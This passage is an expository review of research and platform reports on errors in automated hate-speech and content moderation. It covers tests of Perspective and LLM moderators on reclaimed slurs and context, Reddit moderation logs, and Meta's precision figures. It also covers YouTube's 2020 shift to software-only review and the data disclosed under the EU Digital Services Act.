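An error rate for a moderation service means little without a description of the posts used to measure it. Perspective hardly ever flagged harmless text from Civil Comments, but on HateXplain all five services, including Perspective, wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts.

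Thresholds explain part of the variation. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, but its ROC AUC there was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds, since a small website may keep the one it started with.

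To look for the cause of the errors, the researchers also compared scores for pairs of sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Replacing the word for a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from OpenAI's service changed least after such swaps. Google's service flagged 385 sentences in a set of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

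They then read 928 of the harmless texts that the services had flagged. Counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of each service's mistakes, and reclaimed slurs up to 10%. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up between 6% and 27%. These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't show how often a service misjudges counterspeech. They suggest that some services still had trouble with much simpler sentences in 2024.

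Two of the researchers read these texts and thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed mistakes, depending on the service, were hateful despite their original labels. They marked another 9% to 17% as unsure, in some cases because they needed more context. The services' true rates of wrongful flagging are therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows.

### The same sentence in seven systems

If two platforms have the same rule against hate speech but buy different moderation software, one might remove a post that the other leaves up. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) studied this in *Model-Dependent Moderation* with more than 1.3 million generated sentences. Most combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and sometimes a call to action. The groups included races and religions, among them Christians, as well as "woke people" and anti-vaxxers. Other sentences said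 something positive or neutral about the same groups.

Researchers sent the same sentences to four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), to the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and to Perspective. For identical hostile sentences about "woke people", the average hate score ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 with Mistral's.

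Part of that gap exists because the services use different scales. Fasching and Lelkes calculated that OpenAI's service flags a post at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. A score of 0.5 therefore means "hate speech" on OpenAI's service and "acceptable" on Mistral's, so comparing average scores can't show how often the two reach different verdicts.

The differences are harder to dismiss for positive sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. This suggests that the slur outweighed the praise in Claude's scoring, while the praise outweighed the slur in OpenAI's.

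It is not obvious which of them was right. Fasching and Lelkes treat sentences that combine a compliment with an insult as implicit hate speech. HateCheck includes sentences in which a speaker cheerfully applies a slur to himself, and counts them as harmless. A tool that flagged every slur would therefore do well by Fasching and Lelkes's standard and badly by HateCheck's. Human readers would want to know who was speaking, but neither test includes that information.

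Positive sentences without slurs caused far fewer problems, and most of the systems gave them an average score below 0.02. Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1, partly because the group mentioned affected their scores. For example, Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes list the high score as a false positive, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would consider it correct.

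### Language models on real comments

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three language models on real YouTube comments instead of sentences written from a template. The study used 5,080 comments from four videos that had attracted a lot of abuse, and two people labelled each comment as harmful or not. The models judged the comments one at a time, all with the same short prompt. The table below shows their results, and its last column applies their error rates to videos where only 1% of comments are harmful.

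| Model | Precision | Recall | Harmless comments flagged | Precision if 1% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 84% | 3.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 87% | 9.5% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 72% | 2.2% | 25% |

Claude 3 Opus wrongly flagged the fewest comments and missed the most abuse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse. Muminovic suggests that a platform should choose according to which error it considers worse. The test makes all three models look more reliable than they would be in practice, because 26% of its comments were harmful, far more than under an ordinary video. If only 1% were harmful, most of the comments each model flagged would be harmless. This estimate is pessimistic, since calmer videos presumably attract fewer borderline comments, but a platform would need to check it before removing posts based on any of these models alone.

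GPT-4.1 missed the insult "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude 3 Opus missed "Send this man back to Arkham", which refers to the asylum in the Batman stories. Both insults use friendly or neutral words. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the opposite mistake and flagged comments that said "please take care of yourself". Muminovic found that the models often reacted to emotional language, including words about mental health, whether or not the writer was being kind.

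Some of these errors come from missing information. The prompt told the models to understand the context but gave them only the comment. Without the thread, "You just gonna act like nothing happened?" could be a joke between friends or part of a campaign against someone. Some of the abuse was also collective, with viewers urging one another to unfollow a creator so that he would "fall off". One such comment is mild, and the harm comes from the many others around it. The hospital remark is different because its cruelty is clear without the thread.

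The three models seldom flagged the same harmless comments. Only 12 were flagged by all three, although Gemini 1.5 Pro alone flagged 354. A platform could therefore avoid many wrongful removals by acting only when two models agree, but it would miss more abuse and have to pay for two models.

Muminovic and another annotator with a similar background labeled the comments. They agreed on 91% of them before discussing the rest. A different pair might have judged the sarcastic comments differently.

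### Reclaimed slurs in 2026

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) is the most direct test of how moderation tools handle reclaimed slurs. It used 300 posts, each containing the n-word, the b-word or a homophobic slur. At least five members of the community that had reclaimed the word labelled each post, assuming that its author was also a member. The researchers compared these labels with the output of four general language models, four systems made for moderation, and Perspective.

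About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Chance and Chang also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For all three slurs together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30.

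WildGuard flagged every post containing a reclaimed slur, but this result is less serious than it looks because its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, not tweets. That design difference doesn't explain the general models' errors, since Chance and Chang asked them directly whether the slur was reclaimed.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 agreed with the annotators more often when given definitions, but Llama 3 agreed less often. The biggest improvement came from ShieldGemma, a moderation model, when the researchers added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the added line lowered the scores it gave to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. The model had become more lenient towards slurs in general, which can improve results on a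 test where most of the slurs are reclaimed even if the model is no better at telling the two uses apart.

The labels are also unreliable. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected them for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that members of the same community often disagreed about the same post. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The software's results fall in the same order, best for the b-word and worst for the n-word. Chance and Chang think the weak results on the n-word fit a wider pattern in which AI systems serve Black users badly. Disagreement among the annotators is another possible explanation, because it makes the majority label unreliable.

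Disagreement among people is unlikely to fully explain these errors. In HateCheck, at least four in five annotators agreed that the sentences with reclaimed slurs were harmless, but Perspective, an older tool, still flagged all 19 that used a variant of the n-word.

A competition held in early 2026 showed a similar link between human agreement and software performance, this time across languages. In the competition, described in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026), 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed anti-LGBTQ+ slurs in Italian, Spanish and English. Each score below is the average of two F1 scores, one for reclaimed posts and one for all others. As a baseline, the organisers trained a small language model on labelled examples.

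| Language | Agreement among annotators (alpha) | Best entry | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The best English entry, which used Claude 4.5 Haiku and a database of reclaimed terms, was only a modest success, since a system that never recognised a reclaimed slur would score about 0.48 in English. This track was the only one of the competition's five won by a system built around a large language model, though only four teams built such systems.

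The high Italian scores may not reflect much understanding of context either. Three spellings of one slur appeared 61 times in the Italian test posts, always as reclaimed uses, while 451 of the 456 posts containing "trans" were not reclaimed uses, so a system could score well by memorising which word goes with which answer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that systems may also have learned to look for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", because the researchers had used those words to search for posts.

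### Other languages

These tests mostly use English. Muminovic's collection includes Arabic and Indonesian comments, but too few for a separate result. Fasching and Lelkes used only English, and they cite earlier research in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and worse in other languages.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the HateCheck tests to ten languages, including Arabic and Mandarin. The set contains 36,582 sentences, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023), which used it to test ChatGPT. The adaptation dropped reclaimed slurs because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples. Each language has its own insults with their own histories, so a test of reclaimed slurs has to be built from scratch with people who speak the language, as Ferrando and colleagues did.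 Passing the multilingual tests therefore doesn't show how well a tool handles reclaimed slurs in Arabic or Hindi.

### Adding the author, the rules or the surrounding text

The competition on reclaimed slurs tested whether context about the speaker reduces errors. In one part, systems saw only the post. In the other, for Italian and Spanish, they also saw the short biography on the author's profile. Of the 24 entries tested both ways, including the baselines, 15 did worse with the biography. The largest gain in score was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15.

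Some teams blamed the biographies, which often contained text like "Music lover" or "Madrid". Such text doesn't show whether the author has reclaimed a slur, and it added irrelevant words for the software to react to. One team trained a model to estimate how likely each author was to be LGBTQ+. Its results were below the baseline in Italian and about level with it in Spanish. Even if the method had worked, a platform using it would be guessing whether its users are LGBTQ+ to decide which words they may write, and many users would find that worse than a wrongful removal.

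Context also includes the rules of the community where someone posts. Neumann and colleagues doubted that a model would follow such rules reliably, and *GMP* (2026) provides some evidence for that doubt. It tested more than 20 language models with rules that changed from one case to the next, and the models struggled when a rule contradicted judgments they had learned in training. This could be a problem for communities with unusual standards. In a forum whose members invite insults, for example, a model may keep removing them even if the moderators clearly allow them.

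Written rules can also be long, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) counts 9,412 words in the content policies of X, formerly Twitter. The paper tests models that can read both images and text on posts from the social network Bluesky, and compares giving them the written policy with showing them earlier moderation decisions and letting them generalise. Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, reached an F1 score of 0.52, about as good as the leading commercial models. That score is too low for automatic removal, though it might be good enough for choosing which posts a person should look at first. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, was ineffective without further adaptation.

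The wording of a prompt also affects results, but apparently less with larger models. *The Gray Area* (2026) found this in a study of Reddit comments on which moderators disagreed, using 11 differently worded prompts that included the subreddit's rules.

The context moderators most often need is the thread, but the offending sentence can be hard to find there because it may be one of a hundred. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists of up to about 4,500 words. They then asked three small models (versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters) to give the numbers of the harmful sentences.

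When the researchers added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, Llama 3 and the other two models found fewer of the harmful ones. Llama 3 did best when the harmful sentences came near the beginning, and it recognised open insults more reliably than veiled ones. In a long list, it estimated roughly the right number of harmful sentences but often picked the wrong ones.

When given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 made a different error and flagged far too many, marking 71% as hateful in a collection where 38% were. When given a long list, it flagged sentences less readily but overlooked more.

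These lists were random sentences from social media, and a real thread is easier in one respect because each message helps explain the next. The models were also small, even by 2025 standards. Still, the experiment suggests that a moderation system that puts a whole thread in the prompt to supply missing context should mark the message to be judged, or the model may overlook it.

### What newer models have and haven't fixed

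Moderation tools make fewer errors than they used to on sentences that praise or merely mention a group. Perspective flagged almost half of HateCheck's compliments in 2020, while in Fasching and Lelkes's test most systems of the GPT-4o generation gave positive sentences scores near zero. The tools have probably also become better at handling quoted abuse. Perspective flagged 84% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, whereas GPT-4 misread about a fifth of such mentions in the 2024 tests by Gligorić and colleagues. That error rate would still lead to many wrongful removals if a platform acted on the results automatically.

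Models of the GPT-4.1 generation still misjudged sarcasm and coded insults in 2025. Reclaimed slurs seem to be the most persistent problem. GPT-4o and its contemporaries agreed with community members little more than chance would predict, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a later model, won the English part of the competition with a score of only 0.64.

All of these comparisons use results from different tests, so they can't show how large the improvement was. Running HateCheck's sentences through each new model would measure it better, but the sentences have been public since 2020, so a recent model might score well only because they were in its training data. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing new pairs of the same kind and keeping them private until they have tested the models.

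Recent papers can also describe older models. Chance and Chang published their paper in November 2026, but the models they tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones. Their findings apply to what platforms were using two years earlier, which some still use because small models are cheap. Perspective processed 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues, but Google is now retiring it. Five years of findings about its mistakes explain many past removals but are of little use for predicting future ones.

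HateCheck, *GMP* and the YouTube comments consist only of text, so they don't test how the software handles memes, in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption can combine into an insult. None of the three gives the software an author's history or a real thread.

Controlled tests also cannot show how much an error matters in practice. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 80% of the posts that quote abuse in order to condemn it. Members of a cookery forum might lose one post a year, while a support group for victims of harassment could lose much of what people write. To find out how many people an error affects, researchers need records from the communities themselves that show how often members write such posts.

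## What moderation logs and company reports show

Moderation logs and company reports cover real decisions, often millions at a time. However, a log entry records only what a moderator or software did, not whether the decision was right. Somebody has to review a post again to find a mistake, and most posts are never reviewed twice. What these records can show therefore depends on who rechecked the posts and how they chose them.

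### When Reddit's moderators overrule each other

Some subreddits publish their moderation logs by inviting an account called publicmodlogs, which copies every action to a public feed. *The Gray Area* uses five years of these logs from 24 communities. The researchers kept only approvals and removals, and left out everything after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in case language models had changed how moderators worked. That left 4.27 million actions on about 3.7 million comments.

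The researchers treated any account with "auto", "bot" or "modlogs" in its name as a bot, so a bot with any other name would count as a person. By this rule, 67 bots took 44% of the actions and 783 people took the rest.

A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment. For example, AutoModerator might remove a comment because of a word filter, one moderator might restore it, and another might remove it again. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Of the disputed cases, 54% involved only people and 46% involved at least one bot.

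The paper describes one in seven as the share of cases, but its printed calculation divides one count of actions by another. If that calculation is right, moderators disputed at most about 8% of comments, because every disputed comment has at least two actions.

The paper also reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. This seems to be a share of the disputes that involved a bot, because more than half of all disputes involved none. If so, a person made the final decision after a bot had acted in about 40% of all disputes. In 93% of these sequences, the bot removed the comment and a person approved it immediately afterwards.

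Many of the bots' mistakes were crude. AutoModerator removed a comment from a self-described "fellow europoor" joking about his body fat, because a racism filter contained the word "europoor". In another community it removed a comment containing "entrenched", because a filter meant to block discussion of transgender topics searched for "tren". A system that judged the whole sentence would probably have avoided both errors without knowing anything about the thread or the speaker.

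Bots took about 1.9 million of the actions. People disputed fewer than a fifth of these, but the rest weren't necessarily correct. The researchers found that political communities had AutoModerator remove comments containing words like "idiot", including one from someone who was "scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed such removals. The moderators may have wanted a strict filter, or nobody may have reviewed the removals. The reversal rate is therefore better treated as a rough minimum for the bots' error rate.

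Reversals are only a rough measure of moderation errors because some of them didn't correct a mistake. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put an entire thread under review. If moderators removed all the comments in a heated thread and later restored them, the logs would contain many reversals even though nobody had misjudged any individual comment.

The logs also give some idea of which rules cause disagreement. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments came with a reason the researchers could interpret, and they excluded those that moderators had handled as part of a whole thread. Among the rest, trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which groups from one subreddit disrupt another, were also more common among disputed cases. Rules about format, such as a minimum comment length,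 were more common among undisputed ones. This fits the argument that moderation becomes difficult when a decision depends on what somebody meant.

When one moderator overruled another, the one who made the reversal had been moderating for 51 days longer on average. The researchers conclude that experienced moderators correct inexperienced ones. But 51 days is a short time in a group where some people had been moderating since 2012, and senior moderators' decisions may stand because of their rank, whether or not they are right.

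The 24 communities are not typical of Reddit. They chose to publish their logs, and most of them, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, discuss political or controversial subjects. A forum about houseplants might have fewer disputes. The logs also cover the word filters and patterns used in 2022 and earlier, not the language models that Reddit now offers its moderators.

### Language models on 24,000 logged cases

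The researchers also tested whether language models would reach the same decisions as the moderators. They took 1,000 cases from each community, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of approvals and removals in each half. They gave each of six models the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and asked it to choose between approval and removal. They counted the last action in the log as the right answer.

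The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. On a balanced set of cases, random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Kind of case | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Disputed, people only | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

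The models did worse when people disagreed, and the paper emphasises this gap. But even on undisputed decisions, they did little better than guessing. If a platform had let any of them moderate these communities alone, human moderators would have had to reverse a great many of its decisions.

The models may have done badly because they weren't given the thread. A moderator removed one comment that said "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentioned buying during a quiet spell at work. Nothing in the text explains the removal. The comment might have been off topic, or part of a thread that the moderators were clearing. Some of the models' mistakes may also reflect inconsistent moderation, since the last person to act on a comment isn't always right.

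To test how well the text alone predicts each outcome, the researchers trained a smaller classifier on the comments and compared its confidence in the right outcome with that of a baseline that ignored the comment. The text helped least when people had disagreed among themselves and in undisputed cases involving a bot. It helped more when people had overruled a bot than in ordinary undisputed decisions. This fits the examples above, in which a reader can tell from the sentence that the filter was wrong.

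The researchers conclude from this that more capable models may still not be enough for the hardest cases, and that communities should send these to several moderators or to experienced ones. Their measurement supports a narrower conclusion, that the comment alone often doesn't contain what a moderator needs. It doesn't measure how well a model would do if it also had the thread, the author's history and the moderators' earlier decisions. The models they tested are also well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026.

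The estimated chance that Llama 70B agreed with a moderator on a disputed case also varied by community, from about 46% to 60% between typical communities, even though its prompt included each community's rules. Some moderators may apply unwritten rules, or apply the written ones in ways an outsider wouldn't expect.

### How Meta counts its mistakes

Large platforms don't publish logs like these. Meta instead estimates its own errors from a sample of its removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label each sampled post again to estimate precision. Sometimes two people label a post and a third settles any disagreement. Because the estimate comes from a sample, Meta calculates a range that it expects to contain the true figure 95% of the time.

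Unlike appeals, this method should also pick up wrongful removals that nobody contested. But Meta writes the policies, trains the labellers and publishes only the result. If the labellers judge a post without its thread, they may repeat the original mistake and count it as a correct removal. Meta doesn't say in its description whether they receive the thread.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision, the share of removals that were correct, as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was above 87%, so wrongful removals there would have fallen from as many as 13 in every 100 to about 8. These figures cover removals by people as well as by software, so they don't give an error rate for automated moderation.

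Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals. According to its *False Positive Volume* (2025), it measures precision separately for each policy, multiplies the error rate by the number of removals under that policy, and adds up the results. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, reports totals of more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025.

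Those counts add up to about 53 million wrongful removals. At the precision Meta reported, it must have removed roughly 490 million items, so about one removal in nine was wrong. If people produced 200 billion items that quarter, the 53 million mistakes are about 0.03% of the total, which includes billions of holiday photographs and birthday messages that nobody considered removing.

The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how likely their next post is to be removed by mistake. One in nine is more informative for someone whose post has just been removed, though it is an average over very different kinds of post.

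Spam dominates that average. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam at the start of 2025 and acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content. Even if all 3.4 million hateful content decisions had been wrong, precision for the two categories combined would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Outsiders would need precision figures for each policy to see errors in a category as small as hateful content. Meta must already have these figures, since it uses them to calculate its totals.

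An average over several months can also hide a brief rise in mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms for what Meta called "a very brief period". The company said its rate of mistakes had otherwise stayed the same.

### Fewer mistakes and more missed harm

A platform can make fewer wrongful removals by removing less. In January 2025, Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and stopped proactively searching for all but the most serious violations. According to Engadget, Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, and the number of posts it acted on for hateful content was the lowest since 2018. By the second quarter, Meta reported that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

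Removing less content would have produced some of that improvement without any gain in accuracy. If a company halves its removals and its precision stays the same, its wrongful removals also halve. Meta may also have become more accurate, but the 75% figure doesn't separate the two effects.

Harmful posts that Meta leaves up affect its prevalence figures but not its precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to changes the company had made to reduce mistakes. Meta then took further steps to reduce that content. Companies rarely describe so directly the trade-off between removing posts by mistake and leaving harmful ones up.

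A rise in prevalence can have other causes. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%, which Meta attributed to world events. Measured prevalence can also change even if what people see stays the same. In 2025, Meta said an apparent rise in nudity was largely due to new training that had affected how its reviewers labelled samples. Precision also relies on labelled samples, so it could change for the same reason.

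### Meta hands review to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors for moderation decisions. It said that in early tests the systems had caught twice as much content soliciting sex as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

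In June, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta expected them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) describes the same report as a plan for AI to do 90% of all content review. That would be a much larger change. The remaining human work could be concentrated in the categories where context matters most, or spread thinly over everything.

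According to heise, Meta's internal tests found that language models made 13% fewer errors on average than people and found 10% more violations. Making moderation stricter or more lenient wouldn't normally improve both measures at once. But a model could be far better than people at recognising fake celebrity accounts and worse at recognising reclaimed slurs, and still make 13% fewer errors overall.

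A comparison with human reviewers also depends on how accurate those reviewers were. In the studies of human judges, people who saw only the post made many mistakes. Meta says it compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a model only when it consistently does better than existing methods. Agreement with the experts is a sensible test if they have enough context to be right and judge the sort of posts the model will face after deployment.

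Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, and that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta denied this. Employees had also been told to switch from Google's Gemini to Muse Spark, Meta's own model. Test results for one model may not hold for another, so a switch like this requires a new comparison.

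Outsiders can check very little of this because they can't see the test posts, the results for each policy or the wrong decisions. They can see that Facebook's precision was about the same in the first half of 2026 as in late 2025, which makes a sudden collapse in overall accuracy unlikely. They can also see that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. In March, Meta said that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports, so software may now help both to enforce the policies and to estimate how well enforcement works.

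Independent researchers could learn much more from a few thousand randomly chosen decisions in each category, with the threads included and private details removed. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, announces a study that will advise the industry on using language models for moderation while protecting free expression and reducing harm.

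### YouTube without its reviewers, 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without a person checking them first. The company's figures before and after the change were as follows.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
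| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals nearly doubled, but reinstatements almost quadrupled. This suggests that many of the additional removals were mistakes of the kind human reviewers had been catching before they affected anyone. YouTube brought back more human review later that year.

YouTube also chose at the time to accept lower accuracy in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, because it preferred removing too much to missing something dangerous. The figures therefore combine the effects of losing the reviewers and lowering the threshold for removal. People in lockdown may also have uploaded different videos or had more time to appeal.

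Even in the second quarter, creators appealed fewer than 3% of the removals. Some of those who didn't appeal had no grounds to, such as spammers, who don't usually expect to win. Others may not have known they could appeal, or may not have cared enough about the video. The 161,000 reinstatements include only the mistakes that appeals uncovered, and nobody knows how many of the 11 million uncontested removals were wrong.

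YouTube's software in 2020 was much weaker than the models Meta uses now, so Meta's transition may not go the same way. Meta is also testing its models in advance, while YouTube had to act within weeks. Still, a platform that stops having people review content before removal relies much more on appeals to catch its mistakes.

### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders more evidence than companies chose to publish. Platforms must give reasons for their moderation decisions under Article 17 and run a complaints system under Article 20. Article 24(5) requires all but small platforms to send their statements of reasons, with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission. Article 21 lets users take disputes to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't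 have to follow its decision.

The DSA Transparency Database opened in September 2023. Each record gives the grounds for a moderation decision, the kind of content, the restriction, and whether the platform used automation to find the content or to decide the case. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social networks in the EU submitted in the first 100 days. They found large differences in how the companies moderated, and many inconsistencies between the records and the companies' own transparency reports, most of them at X.

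In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database left platforms too much discretion over what to disclose. A company could, for example, file a decision under "scope of platform service", a category so broad that it hardly explains why a post came down. The records also leave out the post itself, so researchers can count automated decisions and compare the stated grounds but can't check whether any particular decision was right.

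The transparency reports that the same law requires are more useful on this point because they include the results of complaints. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% automatically. The automated share varied greatly between policies.

| Policy | Items removed | Removed automatically | Complaints | Restored, as a share of complaints |
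|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 71% | 86,075 | 41% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |

Facebook automated almost all removals for spam and nudity but had people make most decisions about bullying and threats. This suggests that in 2025 Meta was reluctant to trust software with the categories that depend most on context, although it still automated about half of its hateful conduct removals. Its move to language models in 2026 will probably soon make these figures outdated.

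The last column seems to contradict the idea that context-dependent decisions go wrong most often. After complaints, Facebook restored more than half of the contested nudity removals, but only about one in eight of those for hateful conduct. One explanation is that the hateful conduct decisions were better, since people had made half of them. Another is that a nudity mistake is easy to recognise, as when software takes a photograph of a desert for bare skin, while a second reviewer of a joke or a quoted slur may see the same words without the thread and repeat the mistake. Meta's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They include the median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram, which was 0.9 hours, but they don't measure how carefully anyone looked.

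People also complained about some decisions far more than others, with roughly 23 complaints for every 100 bullying removals and fewer than four for every 100 spam removals. This is partly because spammers seldom complain. The rates are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

Meta publishes a more direct indicator of its software's accuracy, the share of automatic actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, the share was 4.1%. For ordinary content on Facebook alone, it varied by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German and 23.1% in Italian. The combined figure is lower than the figure for any single language, presumably because it covers a wider range of actions.

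Meta's rates for Italian and Slovenian may differ because Italians appeal more often, or because the posts that Meta removes in Italian are of a different kind. Its software is unlikely to understand Slovenian better than Italian, because Slovenian has far fewer speakers and so there is much less text to learn from. Meta calls the rate only "directionally approximate", because some errors never lead to a restoration and some restorations don't follow from an error.

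In the same report, Facebook users in the EU made 2.25 million complaints about removals of their own content and 1.94 million about content they had reported but Facebook had left up. This complicates Douek's point that people appeal mostly to get their own content back. Facebook removed about 10% of the reported items after looking again, so its complaints system does provide information about harmful posts it missed, at least when people have an easy way to object.

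### How often outside bodies disagree with platforms

Facebook reviews complaints about its own decisions, so an independent verdict is more useful. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under Article 21, covers disputes about six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026, most of them about Facebook and Instagram. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and included enough information.

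The centre had issued 10,285 decisions by the end of March, and users won 88% of them. In 7,378 cases, the centre decided for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content, so most of the wins are not findings that the platform was wrong. The centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overturned |
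|---|---|---|
| The platform left a post up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Almost half the cases the centre reviewed were about hate speech that a platform had left up, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. It also reviewed 77 removals for hate speech and reversed 35. In its view, platforms applied the same policy too weakly in some cases and too strictly in others, as one would expect if they often misread posts. A platform that changed only its threshold for removing posts would improve one of these figures and worsen the other.

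The 52% reversal rate covers only disputes that reached the centre, which reviewed just 341 removals from Facebook in a year, while Facebook made millions. People take a dispute to an outside body when they feel strongly and think they have a case, so Meta's estimate that about one in ten of all removals is wrong could still be accurate. But some people with good cases will have given up before reaching the centre, or never heard of it.

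The centre's overturn rates don't separate automatic decisions from human ones, so they also don't show how much software contributed to the errors. If platforms told the centre which decisions were automatic, as they already must in their statements to users, it could compare the two for the same policy.

The system works worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 disputes within the centre's scope concerned them, but the centre decided fewer than 150 on their merits because platforms rarely supplied the relevant content. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. A user may therefore win by default without anyone having examined why the platform suspended the account.

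Winning doesn't guarantee that the account or post is restored either, because platforms can decline to follow the centre's decision, and they don't consistently report whether they comply. The centre takes an average of 65 days to decide. Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards for handling these cases, including what content a platform should hand over.

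## Why emotional content spreads and is hard to moderate

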